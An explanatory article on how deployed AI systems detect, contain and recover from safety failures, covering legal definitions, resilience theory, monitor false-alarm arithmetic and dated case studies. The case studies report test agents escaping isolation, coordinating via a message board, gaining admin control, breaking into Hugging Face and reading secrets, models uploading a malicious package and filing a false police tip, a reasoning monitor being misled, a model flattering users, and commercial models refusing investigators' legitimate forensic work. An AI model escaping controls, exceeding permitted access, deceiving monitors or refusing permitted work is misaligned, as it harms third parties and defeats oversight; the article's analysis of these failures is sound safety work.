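# How deployed AI systems recover after safety failures

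## What recovery means after an AI system has failed

Recovery from an AI failure begins once a deployed system has caused harm or gone outside the limits its developers set. It means regaining control of the system, restoring acceptable service and repairing the damage that can still be repaired. AI safety has focused more on prevention, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests and testing them before release. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluations before release cover the failures somebody anticipated, under controlled conditions, and that real use can produce others.

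Most of the vocabulary for recovery predates today's AI. Computer security has a standard account of how an organisation handles an incident. Researchers who study accidents in fields such as aviation developed the idea of resilience. In the early 2000s, a group of computer scientists argued that repairing failures quickly can be worth as much as making them rare. These ideas need some adjustment before they apply to chatbots.

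### The parts of a deployed system

A chatbot or an AI agent (a program in which a model takes actions, such as sending email or editing files, on someone's behalf) has several parts, though people speak of "the model" failing. An operator can change most of these parts separately. The weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model responds to a given text. Nobody can reliably edit them to correct a single bad behavior, so the usual remedies are to train the model further or replace it with another version. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation. The operator can rewrite it in minutes, but one careless sentence in it can change the answers that every user gets.

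Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that screen what goes into the model and what comes out. Routing software sends each request to a particular version of the model, so two people who think they are using the same product may get answers from different weights. Tools let a model search the web, run code or make a payment, and each has its own permissions. Stored memory carries notes about a user or a task from one session to the next. Customers' products are applications that companies build on a model they rent access to, with their own prompts and filters, and the model's developer usually cannot edit them.

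After a failure, people often start by changing a part of the system other than the faulty one. A flaw in the weights may take weeks of retraining to remove, while a filter can block its worst effects the same afternoon. An operator who replaces the weights still has to deal with whatever the old version wrote into stored memory and everything it did through its tools. According to Sidhu and colleagues, partner companies, cloud providers and the developers of downstream applications can each have signs of an incident, and none of them can see all the indicators of harm.

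### Failures, incidents and near misses

A safety failure is an event in which a deployed AI system causes harm, or acts outside its intended limits in a way that could cause harm. An incident is the failure and everything people do about it, from onset to closure. A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but did not, such as when an agent with access to a pharmacy's ordering system orders the wrong drug and a pharmacist cancels the order before it ships.

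Lawmakers and international bodies define these terms differently, and they differ most over harm that almost happened. Perset and Aranda (2024) wrote *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They reserve "AI incident" for events that directly or indirectly lead to actual harm. The harm may be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard", a category that explicitly includes near misses. The cancelled drug order would be a hazard. The category also includes risks in a system's design before anything has gone wrong, so the label doesn't distinguish those risks from near misses.

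The EU's AI Act has a narrower term. *Article 3* of the AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

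In every case, something must actually have happened. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) confirms that the Act does not define the word "incident" on its own or attach a reporting duty to it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the definition of a serious incident. Under these rules, the pharmacy has nothing to report.

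The infrastructure clause applies only to irreversible disruptions. The European Commission's draft counts a disruption as irreversible if, for example, it corrupts patient records or financial transactions that nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct. If an agent wipes the patient records of two hospitals and only one has backups to restore them from, the clause applies only to the hospital without backups. The hospital that recovered may be left out of the authorities' statistics, unless a patient came to harm in the meantime and another clause applies. A reporting system built this way will collect the failed recoveries and miss many of the successful ones, which are at least as useful to learn from.

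California SB 53 (2025), a state law on the largest AI models, makes one exception to the rule that harm must have occurred. Its term is "critical safety incident", and three of the four events it covers involve realised harm:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than one billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident
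- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury

The exception in California's definition is a model that deceives its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts even if no one is hurt, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition therefore covers only a narrow kind of near miss. If thieves copied a leading model's weights and no one was physically harmed, the theft clause would not apply. Sidhu and colleagues report that New York has since adopted the same definition in its RAISE Act.

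Near misses matter for recovery because they show, without anyone being hurt, how well detection and correction work. Other dangerous industries collect reports of them systematically. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats near-miss reporting as one of the choices in designing an incident reporting system for AI in the United States. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI. The public evidence therefore leans towards failures that hurt somebody, and there is little on how often people caught a failure in time.

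### The stages of an incident

The usual sequence for handling an incident comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose computer security publications are a common reference for companies and government agencies. The 2012 edition of NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* has four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. In April 2025, NIST replaced it with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management*, which arranges the same work under broader functions. For an AI system, it helps to divide the sequence a little more finely and to add the moment the problem starts.

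| Stage | What happens | NIST phase, 2012 | NIST function, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | The faulty behaviour begins | none | none |
| Detection | Someone able to act on the failure recognises it | Detection and analysis | Detect |
| Containment | People stop the failure from spreading or continuing | Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond |
| Correction | People remove or repair the cause | Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond |
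| Return to service | The system goes back into normal use, with checks | Containment, eradication and recovery | Recover |
| Learning | People work out what happened and change their practice | Post-incident activity | Identify (improvement) |

Neither edition gives onset its own phase, because nobody is responding yet. Onset still matters because harm can accumulate from that point, and the 2012 guide lists the time from the beginning of an incident to its discovery among the things worth measuring. For AI systems, the starting point is itself open to argument. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved the questions of when a single incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. If a model's weights contain a flaw from the day of release and the first user runs into it three months later, onset could be either date. The later date makes more sense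 for a safety failure, because a safety failure is an event and a flaw that has not yet affected anything is a hazard.

The stages overlap and sometimes interfere with each other. Responders often return to detection during containment, when they find that the problem has spread further than they thought. Quick correction can also make it harder to learn from the failure. An engineer who restores the old configuration without keeping a copy of the faulty one may destroy evidence of what went wrong. The European Commission's draft restates the rule that providers of high-risk systems investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Its examples include overwriting training data and modifying log files.

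In 2012 NIST also called learning one of the most important parts of incident response and the part organisations most often omit. Its guide at the time described a response cycle that ended with a review meeting, which was realistic because incidents were relatively rare and response was usually over within a day or two. By 2025 recovery often took weeks or months, so in the new edition NIST advised teams to share lessons as soon as they find them.

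The security definition of recovery does not carry over well to AI. In the 2012 guide, recovery means that administrators restore systems to normal operation, for instance from clean backups, and confirm that they function normally. After a break-in, the target is clear because administrators can reverse what the intruder changed. But an AI system can cause harm while every component functions normally. There may be no intruder or malicious file to remove, and an earlier copy of the weights may contain the same flaw. Someone then has to decide what behaviour is acceptable before anyone can restore it.

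### What resilience engineering adds

Resilience engineering is the study of how organisations and technical systems anticipate, absorb, recover from and adapt to disruption. Researchers define resilience differently: some mean an ability, others a process, an outcome or a speed of return. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues, 2023) cites one review that compared 251 definitions, and reports that critics dismiss the word as a buzzword. The glossary defines resilience as the ability to deal with the effects of disruptive events that may be unspecific and unforeseen. Including unforeseen events separates resilience from ordinary risk management, which identifies particular threats and tries to avoid them or soften their impact. Someone managing for resilience assumes that the list of threats is incomplete.

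In 2015 David Woods, an American engineer and one of the founders of resilience engineering, distinguished four senses in which people used the word "resilience". Rebound is a return to normal after a shock. Robustness is the ability to withstand a wider range of disturbances, provided they are of kinds the designers understood. Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch and bring in new resources when events exceed what anyone planned for. Sustained adaptability is the capacity to keep adjusting over years as the system and its surroundings change. Woods considered rebound and robustness the less fruitful ideas. Whether a system rebounds depends on what it had in place before the shock, so studying the rebound alone explains little. Mentges and colleagues, following Woods, describe brittleness, the opposite of graceful extensibility, as sudden collapse at or beyond the edge of a system's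 operating range.

Applied to AI, the four senses require different preparations. A company that can put last week's model back into service has rebound. One that has trained its filters against known tricks has robustness. Graceful extensibility is harder to acquire. A company shows it when a model fails in a way no procedure covers and the company can still find, that same night, an engineer who understands the routing software, a doctor who can judge whether an answer was dangerous, and a manager with the authority to switch the product off. Sustained adaptability would mean that the company can still do all this three model generations later.

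Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, named four abilities that a resilient organisation needs: responding to events, monitoring potential threats, learning from experience and anticipating what may happen later. Responding and learning match stages of an incident, but monitoring and anticipating have to continue when nothing is wrong, which makes them easy to cut from a budget.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents in complex systems, objected to definitions of resilience that cover only what happens after an upset. *Engineering Resilience into Safety-Critical Systems*, a chapter she wrote with colleagues, describes resilience as the ability to "prevent or adapt to changing conditions" to keep control over a property of the system, in this case safety. The dispute is partly about wording, but it also has practical consequences. NIST's 2012 guide supports Leveson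 on these, warning that weak security controls can lead to so many incidents that responders are overwhelmed and recovery is slow and incomplete, which means that an organisation that neglects prevention uses up its capacity to recover. How much weight prevention and recovery should each carry in an argument for safety is a separate dispute.

Resilience engineers have also collected evidence that safeguards can make recovery harder. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025), a set of slides on software agents, draws on a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. In some of them, one automated system compensated for the misbehaviour of another and put the aircraft into an unusual state that made recovery even harder for the crew. False alerts from systems meant to limit failures led crews to take inappropriate actions. Difficulty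 in changing the automation's settings led to late and abrupt transfers of control to the pilots. The eighteen cases were selected because something had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often automation prevented an incident or accident. The findings are also about cockpits, and Woods extends them to AI agents. The extension is plausible, because if a second model corrects an agent's small errors without reporting them, the humans in charge may not learn of the trouble until the errors are too large for it to correct.

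### Availability and its limits

Recovery-oriented computing turned a similar attitude into arithmetic. From 2002 David Patterson at Berkeley, Armando Fox at Stanford and their colleagues argued that hardware faults, software bugs and operators' mistakes are facts to cope with and will never go away entirely. They wanted engineers to put effort into repair. They designed software that could restart one small piece at a time, gave operators an undo function, and injected faults on purpose to see whether recovery worked. Their case rested on a standard formula:

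availability = uptime ÷ (uptime + repair time)

Uptime here is the average time a system runs before it fails, and repair time is the average time needed to get it running again. A service that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and needs 10 hours for each repair has an availability of 1,000 ÷ 1,010, or about 99.0%, which amounts to some 87 hours of downtime a year. Doubling the time between failures raises availability to 2,000 ÷ 2,010, or 99.5%. Halving the repair time has the same effect (1,000 ÷ 1,005), because availability depends only on the ratio of uptime to repair time. Making complex software fail half as often can be very hard, and making it restart twice as fast is often easier, so the group had a strong argument for working on repair.

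The same example shows why availability is a poor measure of safety. The service with the longer uptime fails about 4.4 times a year, and the one with the faster repair fails about 8.7 times. If every failure does its damage in the first few minutes, the second service does twice the damage at identical availability. This mattered less for the internet services that Patterson and Fox had in mind, because most of the harm came from the downtime itself, such as the sales a shop loses while it is offline.

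The formula also fails for AI systems in a more basic way, because it counts a chatbot as up whenever it responds promptly, even if its answers are dangerous. If the operator notices and switches the chatbot off, the formula records downtime, so the action that protects users lowers the score. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) applies failure rates and the mean time between failures to AI, using system status data from platforms such as OpenAI's. Such data can show whether customers could reach a service, but someone has to examine what the system said and did to determine whether its answers were safe.

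### Four things to recover

"Has the system recovered?" is a muddled question, because an AI failure can damage four things that recover separately:

- **Control:** the operator's ability to stop the system, restrict it or change its behaviour.
- **Service:** a product that works acceptably for the people who rely on it.
- **The state of the world:** whatever the system's outputs and actions changed outside it, such as deleted files, payments, published text or a patient's treatment.
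- **The position of the people harmed:** their health, money, reputation and legal standing, and whether they know what happened to them.

Incident guides cover these unevenly. Computer security guides concentrate on control and service, though NIST's 2012 scale of recovery effort ends in a category called "Not Recoverable", which covers cases such as sensitive data that an attacker has stolen and posted publicly. That loss is permanent, even though the servers may be running again within hours. The OECD pays more attention to harm, and its *Name it to tame it* lists reversibility among the dimensions of harm. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident but states that the framework gives no specific guidance on corrective action afterwards.

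An invented but ordinary case shows how much the four can differ. A chain of pharmacies runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. At 9 a.m. on Monday, an employee edits the system prompt to make the answers shorter. The chatbot stops warning people on blood thinners that some common painkillers can cause bleeding, and instead tells them those painkillers are safe. At 8 a.m. on Tuesday, a pharmacist sees one of the answers and reports it, and by 9 a.m. the team has restored the old prompt and checked it. In those 24 hours, 400 people on blood thinners received the bad advice. Ninety of them took the painkillers, and six of those 90 are in hospital.

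By the usual technical standards, this is a good recovery. The chatbot was available for 100% of the two days and was giving sound answers again within a day of the fault. The company could have switched the chatbot off at any moment, so on Monday it lacked knowledge of the fault more than control over the system.

Restoring the prompt does not help the ninety people who have already taken the tablets. Some will take another dose tonight, because the advice is still on their phones and nobody has told them it was wrong. On Tuesday morning the company can still prevent part of the harm, but only by reaching people, and whether it can do that depends on choices it made long before the failure. If it kept logs that link conversations to customers, it can telephone all 400 by the afternoon. If it ran an anonymous service and stored nothing, which many users would have preferred for good reasons,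 it can only post a public notice and hope they see it. Sidhu and colleagues note the same tension between privacy and the records that an investigation needs.

The six in hospital have a different problem. Their doctors may be treating a bleed without knowing its cause, and the patients may not connect it with a chatbot. Medical care may repair some or all of the injury. Compensation can offset lost wages but cannot undo a stroke. None of this starts until someone tells them, and the company, which knows what happened, has a financial reason to keep quiet.

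The legal definitions classify the events of the same 24 hours differently. Under the OECD's definitions, the six injuries make the case an incident, while the 310 people who read the advice and ignored it would on their own have made it a hazard. The EU's draft guidance counts hospitalisation as serious harm to health and accepts indirect causes, so the company would have to report a serious incident if its chatbot falls in the Act's high-risk class. The case falls far short of California's definition of a critical safety incident. If the company closes its file at nine on Tuesday, with the old prompt back in place, it will do so before making the 400 phone calls.

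## How long failures go undetected

In the pharmacy example, the chatbot gave dangerous advice for 24 hours. Nobody who could act knew about it for the first 23, and the repair took the last hour. Detection latency is the time from the start of a failure until someone able to act on it recognizes it. Response time runs from that recognition to an effective correction. Measuring them separately is useful because they have different remedies. A faster repair would have spared customers at most an hour of bad advice, while a pharmacist who read a sample of the answers at noon on Monday could have prevented twenty hours of it.

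Detection latency has two parts. The first runs from onset to the first signal, which may be an alert, a complaint or an odd result that a person or a monitor picks up. An unread log entry does not count. The second runs from that signal to recognition, when someone with the authority to intervene understands that the system is failing. Tracing the cause comes after recognition and is part of response time, but it should be dated separately because people can often stop a failure before they can explain it.

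### What a small release changes

Suppose a company is about to release a new version of a model with a flaw that will harm 500 users a day once everyone has that version. Staff will recognise the pattern after 30 cases and then need two days to fix the flaw. The company can release the new version to everyone at once or to 1% of users first.

| | Full release | 1% release |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per day | 500 | 5 |
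| Time until the 30th case | 86 minutes | 6 days |
| Cases before recognition | 30 | 30 |
| Cases during the two-day response | 1,000 | 10 |
| Total | 1,030 | 40 |

In the small release, the flaw takes a hundred times as long to detect but does about 4% as much harm. Detection latency in hours or days is therefore a poor measure of harm unless it is multiplied by the number of people exposed. Total harm is N + r × s × T, where N is the number of cases staff need to see, r is the daily harm at full release, s is the share of users who have the new version, and T is the response time in days. Release size affects only the second term.

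That result depends on harm appearing immediately. A small release helps most when harm takes time to appear. If each injury takes two weeks to appear, the full release will have harmed 7,030 people by the time the 30th case appears, and the 1% release will have harmed 100.

The arithmetic also assumes that harmed users report the failure. If only one in ten does, staff need 300 cases to see 30, which takes 60 days with the new version released to 1% of users. Few companies would wait that long. If this one releases the new version to everybody after three days, there will have been only 15 cases, too few for staff to recognize the failure even if every harmed user reports it. The staged release will have prevented almost no harm, because everybody will still have the new version during the two-day response.

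### False alarms

An automated monitor can reveal a failure sooner because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining. But serious failures are rare, so even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles 10 million runs a day, 10 of them harmful, and its monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it raises 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 1,100 is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking a day's alarms takes more than 800 hours, the work of about a hundred full-time staff.

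Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive. In about 10 million runs, 10 of them harmful, a setting that catches half the harmful runs and wrongly flags one harmless run in 100,000 would produce 5 true alarms and about 100 false ones, which two people could check in a day. But it would miss 5 harmful runs, compared with 1 at the original 90% catch rate. For half of all alarms to be real at that original rate, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 1.1 million.

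A second monitor can re-check what the first one flags, which helps a great deal if the two make different mistakes. Grouping alarms also helps, because twenty odd requests from the same account in an hour are harder to dismiss than a single one. Even with these measures, a signal can sit in a queue for a long time before anyone recognises what it means, and the failure continues in the meantime.

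### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

The most precisely dated example comes from OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, the company was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment its engineers had meant to isolate from the internet. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were not part of a public product, but the systems they entered were in live use.

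OpenAI's technical report shows that the first signals came early. On May 12 an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in internal software, and others began to use the software as a message board. By May 26 agents had reached the internet through it. Around the same time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access.

On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the network. Responders linked the activity to a hacking test and to the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after agents had overloaded the software and caused an outage, responders followed up on another alert and discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the software. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found, but the incident response leaders still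 did not see the significance of the messages between agents. The tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents were back on the internet.

The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from Saturday, July 11, to July 13, and Hugging Face was the first to notice it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, dates the detection to "earlier this week", roughly two to four days after the intrusion began. The company uses language models to sort its security signals, and several signals taken together revealed the break-in. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

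Hugging Face could tell that AI agents were behind the attack, but not whose model they ran on. Its analysts had to work through a record of more than 17,000 events. The commercial models they tried first refused the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack code from an attacker. The analysts switched to an open-weight model on their own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours, a task that would usually have taken days.

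OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's response began with an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19 about unusual activity on its internal systems, which agents were by then attacking too. At first nobody connected the alert with Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own intrusion. Simon Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking the victim to revoke credentials.

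OpenAI noticed that something was wrong eight days after the intrusion began and connected it with Hugging Face a day later. These figures make the company's detection look slightly better than it was. OpenAI discovered the intrusion through an alert about something else, and it might have taken longer if the agents had left its own infrastructure alone. Recognition came 54 days after the first signals in late May. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

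The response was fast by comparison. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 on July 19, about five and a half hours after the alert. But in those hours, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from OpenAI's own store.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, although OpenAI made it already knowing what to look for. An earlier page would not have been enough by itself, since the staff who received the June 27 alert looked into it and let the run continue. The pause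 rule addresses that problem more directly by making stopping the default when staff are unsure. But false alarms that staff cannot rule out in time will now interrupt legitimate work, so whether staff keep to the rule will depend on how many false alarms they get.

### Failures that waited in the logs

OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Within a day, staff had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Claude's instructions for each test described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

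The earliest of the three incidents dated from April and took about three months to detect. Almost all of that time passed before the first signal, because the evidence was in transcripts that nobody had checked for such incidents. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the activity.

The review also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which went unnoticed for at least six months. According to Anthropic's follow-up assessment in September, the search had overlooked the set of transcripts that contained it. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

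At five minutes each, 9.2 million transcripts would take one person more than 300 years of full-time work. A search on this scale is possible only if a model does most of the reading, so the result depends on that model's judgement. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. In that transcript, Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, and its reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion. The company's new live monitors, which check actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such classifier, which blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

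The Mythos 5 incident also shows that outsiders can stop a failure long before the model's developer knows about it. The model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's automated security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. Anthropic discovered what its model had done only in the July review.

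A much less dangerous failure took longer to find than the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, though the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

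Claude sent the tip on July 18. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its test logs 72 days later, on September 28. Anthropic told the police nine days after that, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They had not noticed it themselves because it had gone to spam and no detective followed it up. The spam filter probably prevented most of the harm, but it also removed the best chance of an early discovery, since a detective following up the tip might have realised that no witness existed.

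### What users notice and evaluations miss

All of these failures left records that somebody could search for a known kind of event, such as internet access where there should have been none. A failure that makes answers worse is harder to search for. Anthropic has published two unusually detailed accounts of such failures: *A postmortem of three recent issues*, about August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about March and April 2026. Both concern the quality of Claude's answers rather than safety, but they explain why a company that tests extensively can be slower than its customers to notice a change.

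| Change | Start | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| A faulty setting put stray characters into answers | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of the next word | August 25–26, 2025 | September 4–12 | 9 to 18 |
| Claude Code, a programming tool, reasoned less by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
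| A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| A new instruction kept answers short | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

The days in the table cover both detection and response. In 2025, users began to complain in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. It had trouble telling the first complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. That is close to the 1% release in the invented example, but nobody knew which users were affected. In a deliberate small release, staff can compare users of the new version with everyone else. Here the affected users were mixed in with everyone else, and the degradation looked random and inconsistent to the company. On August 29, a routine change to the way servers shared traffic made the fault much worse, and at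 its peak it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints jumped the same day, but staff did not immediately connect them with the change.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A test that scores only the final result can miss an earlier mistake that is obvious to the user. Privacy rules also slowed engineers, who could not freely open the conversations where the problems had appeared.

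The causes in 2026 were different. Anthropic made the first change deliberately, after its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence but much faster answers. The company judged the tradeoff worthwhile, but users disagreed. An alarm could not have settled that disagreement, because the monitors would have been measuring a result that Anthropic had already accepted.

The second change was a bug that got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Staff needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The short-answer instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction at once. Anthropic then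 decided that more of its staff should use the exact public version of Claude Code.

Users of a programming tool are good at noticing failures because they run the code and see whether it works. Someone who asks a chatbot about painkillers usually can't check the answer that way. Safety failures of that kind could therefore draw fewer and later complaints than a bug in Claude Code did. But complaints sometimes reveal a safety problem quickly, as they did in 2025 before OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

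*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) provides broader evidence on who notices failures. Chen, Yan and colleagues analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024, and compared them with an equal number from the company's other cloud services. They also labelled a smaller set of severe incidents by hand, recording the symptom, cause and remedy of each.

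People such as engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, against 13.7% in the other services. Monitors caught the rest. The researchers suggest that many of the monitors were adapted from tools for older kinds of service, and that 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 distinct monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents, against 74 in the other services. Invalid output, which included poor answers and malfunctioning content filters, made up 14.5% of the severe incidents, and users often reported it. Most of the other severe incidents were slow service or failed deployments, so the 38.3% mainly reflects reliability problems and only partly harmful answers.

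The monitors for AI services also gave more false alarms. Of the incidents they reported, 11.0% were not real, compared with 3.8% for other services. These rates are not comparable with the 99.9% for the invented monitor above, because the monitors detect different kinds of failure. A typical Microsoft monitor raises an incident when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour, and failures on that scale are much easier to tell from normal operation than one harmful conversation among a million.

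Chen and colleagues give no detection times, so their study cannot show how long the incidents went unnoticed. They report average mitigation times in units that hide the real durations, as Microsoft's policy required. The AI incidents took 1.12 units to mitigate and the others 0.65, a ratio of about 1.7, though the paper gives 1.83 elsewhere. Engineers mitigated incidents faster when a monitor had reported them, partly because the alert often included a link to troubleshooting instructions. The database holds only detected incidents, so if any others went undetected, monitors missed more than 38.3% of the true total.

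### Reporting deadlines

Regulators have set deadlines for reporting serious failures, some as short as a day. Sidhu and colleagues note that the deadlines in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act depend on the type of harm. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign voluntarily, varies its deadlines in a similar way.

| Rule | Time allowed | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
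| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Awareness of the incident |
| EU Code of Practice (the most capable general-purpose models) | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Awareness that the model was involved |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery of the incident, or of the imminent risk |
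| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer's knowledge of the incident |

All four periods start when the company knows something about the failure, so none of them limits how long a failure may go undiscovered. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but it sets no maximum detection time. If Claude's false tip had been a reportable incident, Anthropic could have met a 15-day deadline, because the 72 days before discovery would not have counted and the call to the police came nine days after it.

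When reporting deadlines start at discovery, developers have an incentive not to look for incidents. A developer that searches its logs thoroughly will find more incidents and have more to report, while one that rarely looks can leave most of its failures undetected without breaching a deadline. Anthropic's July review was voluntary, and it left the company with three incidents to explain publicly. A rule could instead require developers to search certain logs at fixed intervals, or to publish the date each incident began alongside the date it was discovered. Publishing both dates would take little work and would at least make slow detection visible.

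The starting points in the table also determine whether time spent tracing the cause counts toward the deadline. Under Article 73, the deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so continuing to investigate does not extend it. Under the Code of Practice, time starts only when the developer learns that its own model was involved. In the Hugging Face case, the victim knew of the intrusion by July 16 at the latest, but OpenAI had no evidence of its models' involvement until July 20. If the Code had applied, OpenAI's time to report would have started on July 20, a week after the intrusion ended.

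## Containing a failure while it is still happening

After someone recognises a failure, the first step is usually to contain it, which means stopping it from continuing or spreading before removing its cause. If a chatbot starts giving out a private person's home address, a filter that blocks addresses can contain the failure within the hour. Correction comes later, when engineers find where the address came from and remove it.

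Containment is also temporary. For example, a company might switch a model off for an afternoon while it investigates a failure. Retiring the model permanently is a separate decision that affects customers more, and a company may make it when nothing is going wrong.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, similarly distinguish containment from what they call remediation. In their example, a user designs a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. Disabling the account contains the incident unless the user has already circulated the design. In that case, the developer can't retrieve the design but can still restrict access to the model so that other users don't repeat the misuse.

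### Five kinds of restriction

O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to prepare restrictions in advance, so that they would have choices between doing nothing and switching everything off. They sorted the restrictions into five classes:

- limits on users, such as blocking particular accounts or serving only approved ones
- limits on frequency, such as capping the number of requests, users or applications
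- limits on capabilities, such as filtering outputs or stopping the model from carrying out tasks on its own
- limits on uses, such as banning high-stakes applications or cutting off web browsing
- shutdown, which ranges from taking a model off the market to destroying it

Developers can combine these five measures. All of them depend on the developer controlling access to the model, so they are largely unenforceable for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

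Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads and sends email for 50,000 businesses. At 10 a.m., a bank reports that criminals are using it to send fake invoices. Staff find 12 accounts sending a total of 6,000 fake invoices an hour and block them all within minutes. Three of the accounts belong to real firms whose passwords the criminals had stolen, and those firms lose their assistant in the middle of a working day. By 11 a.m., the criminals have opened 40 new accounts and are sending 20,000 fake invoices an hour.

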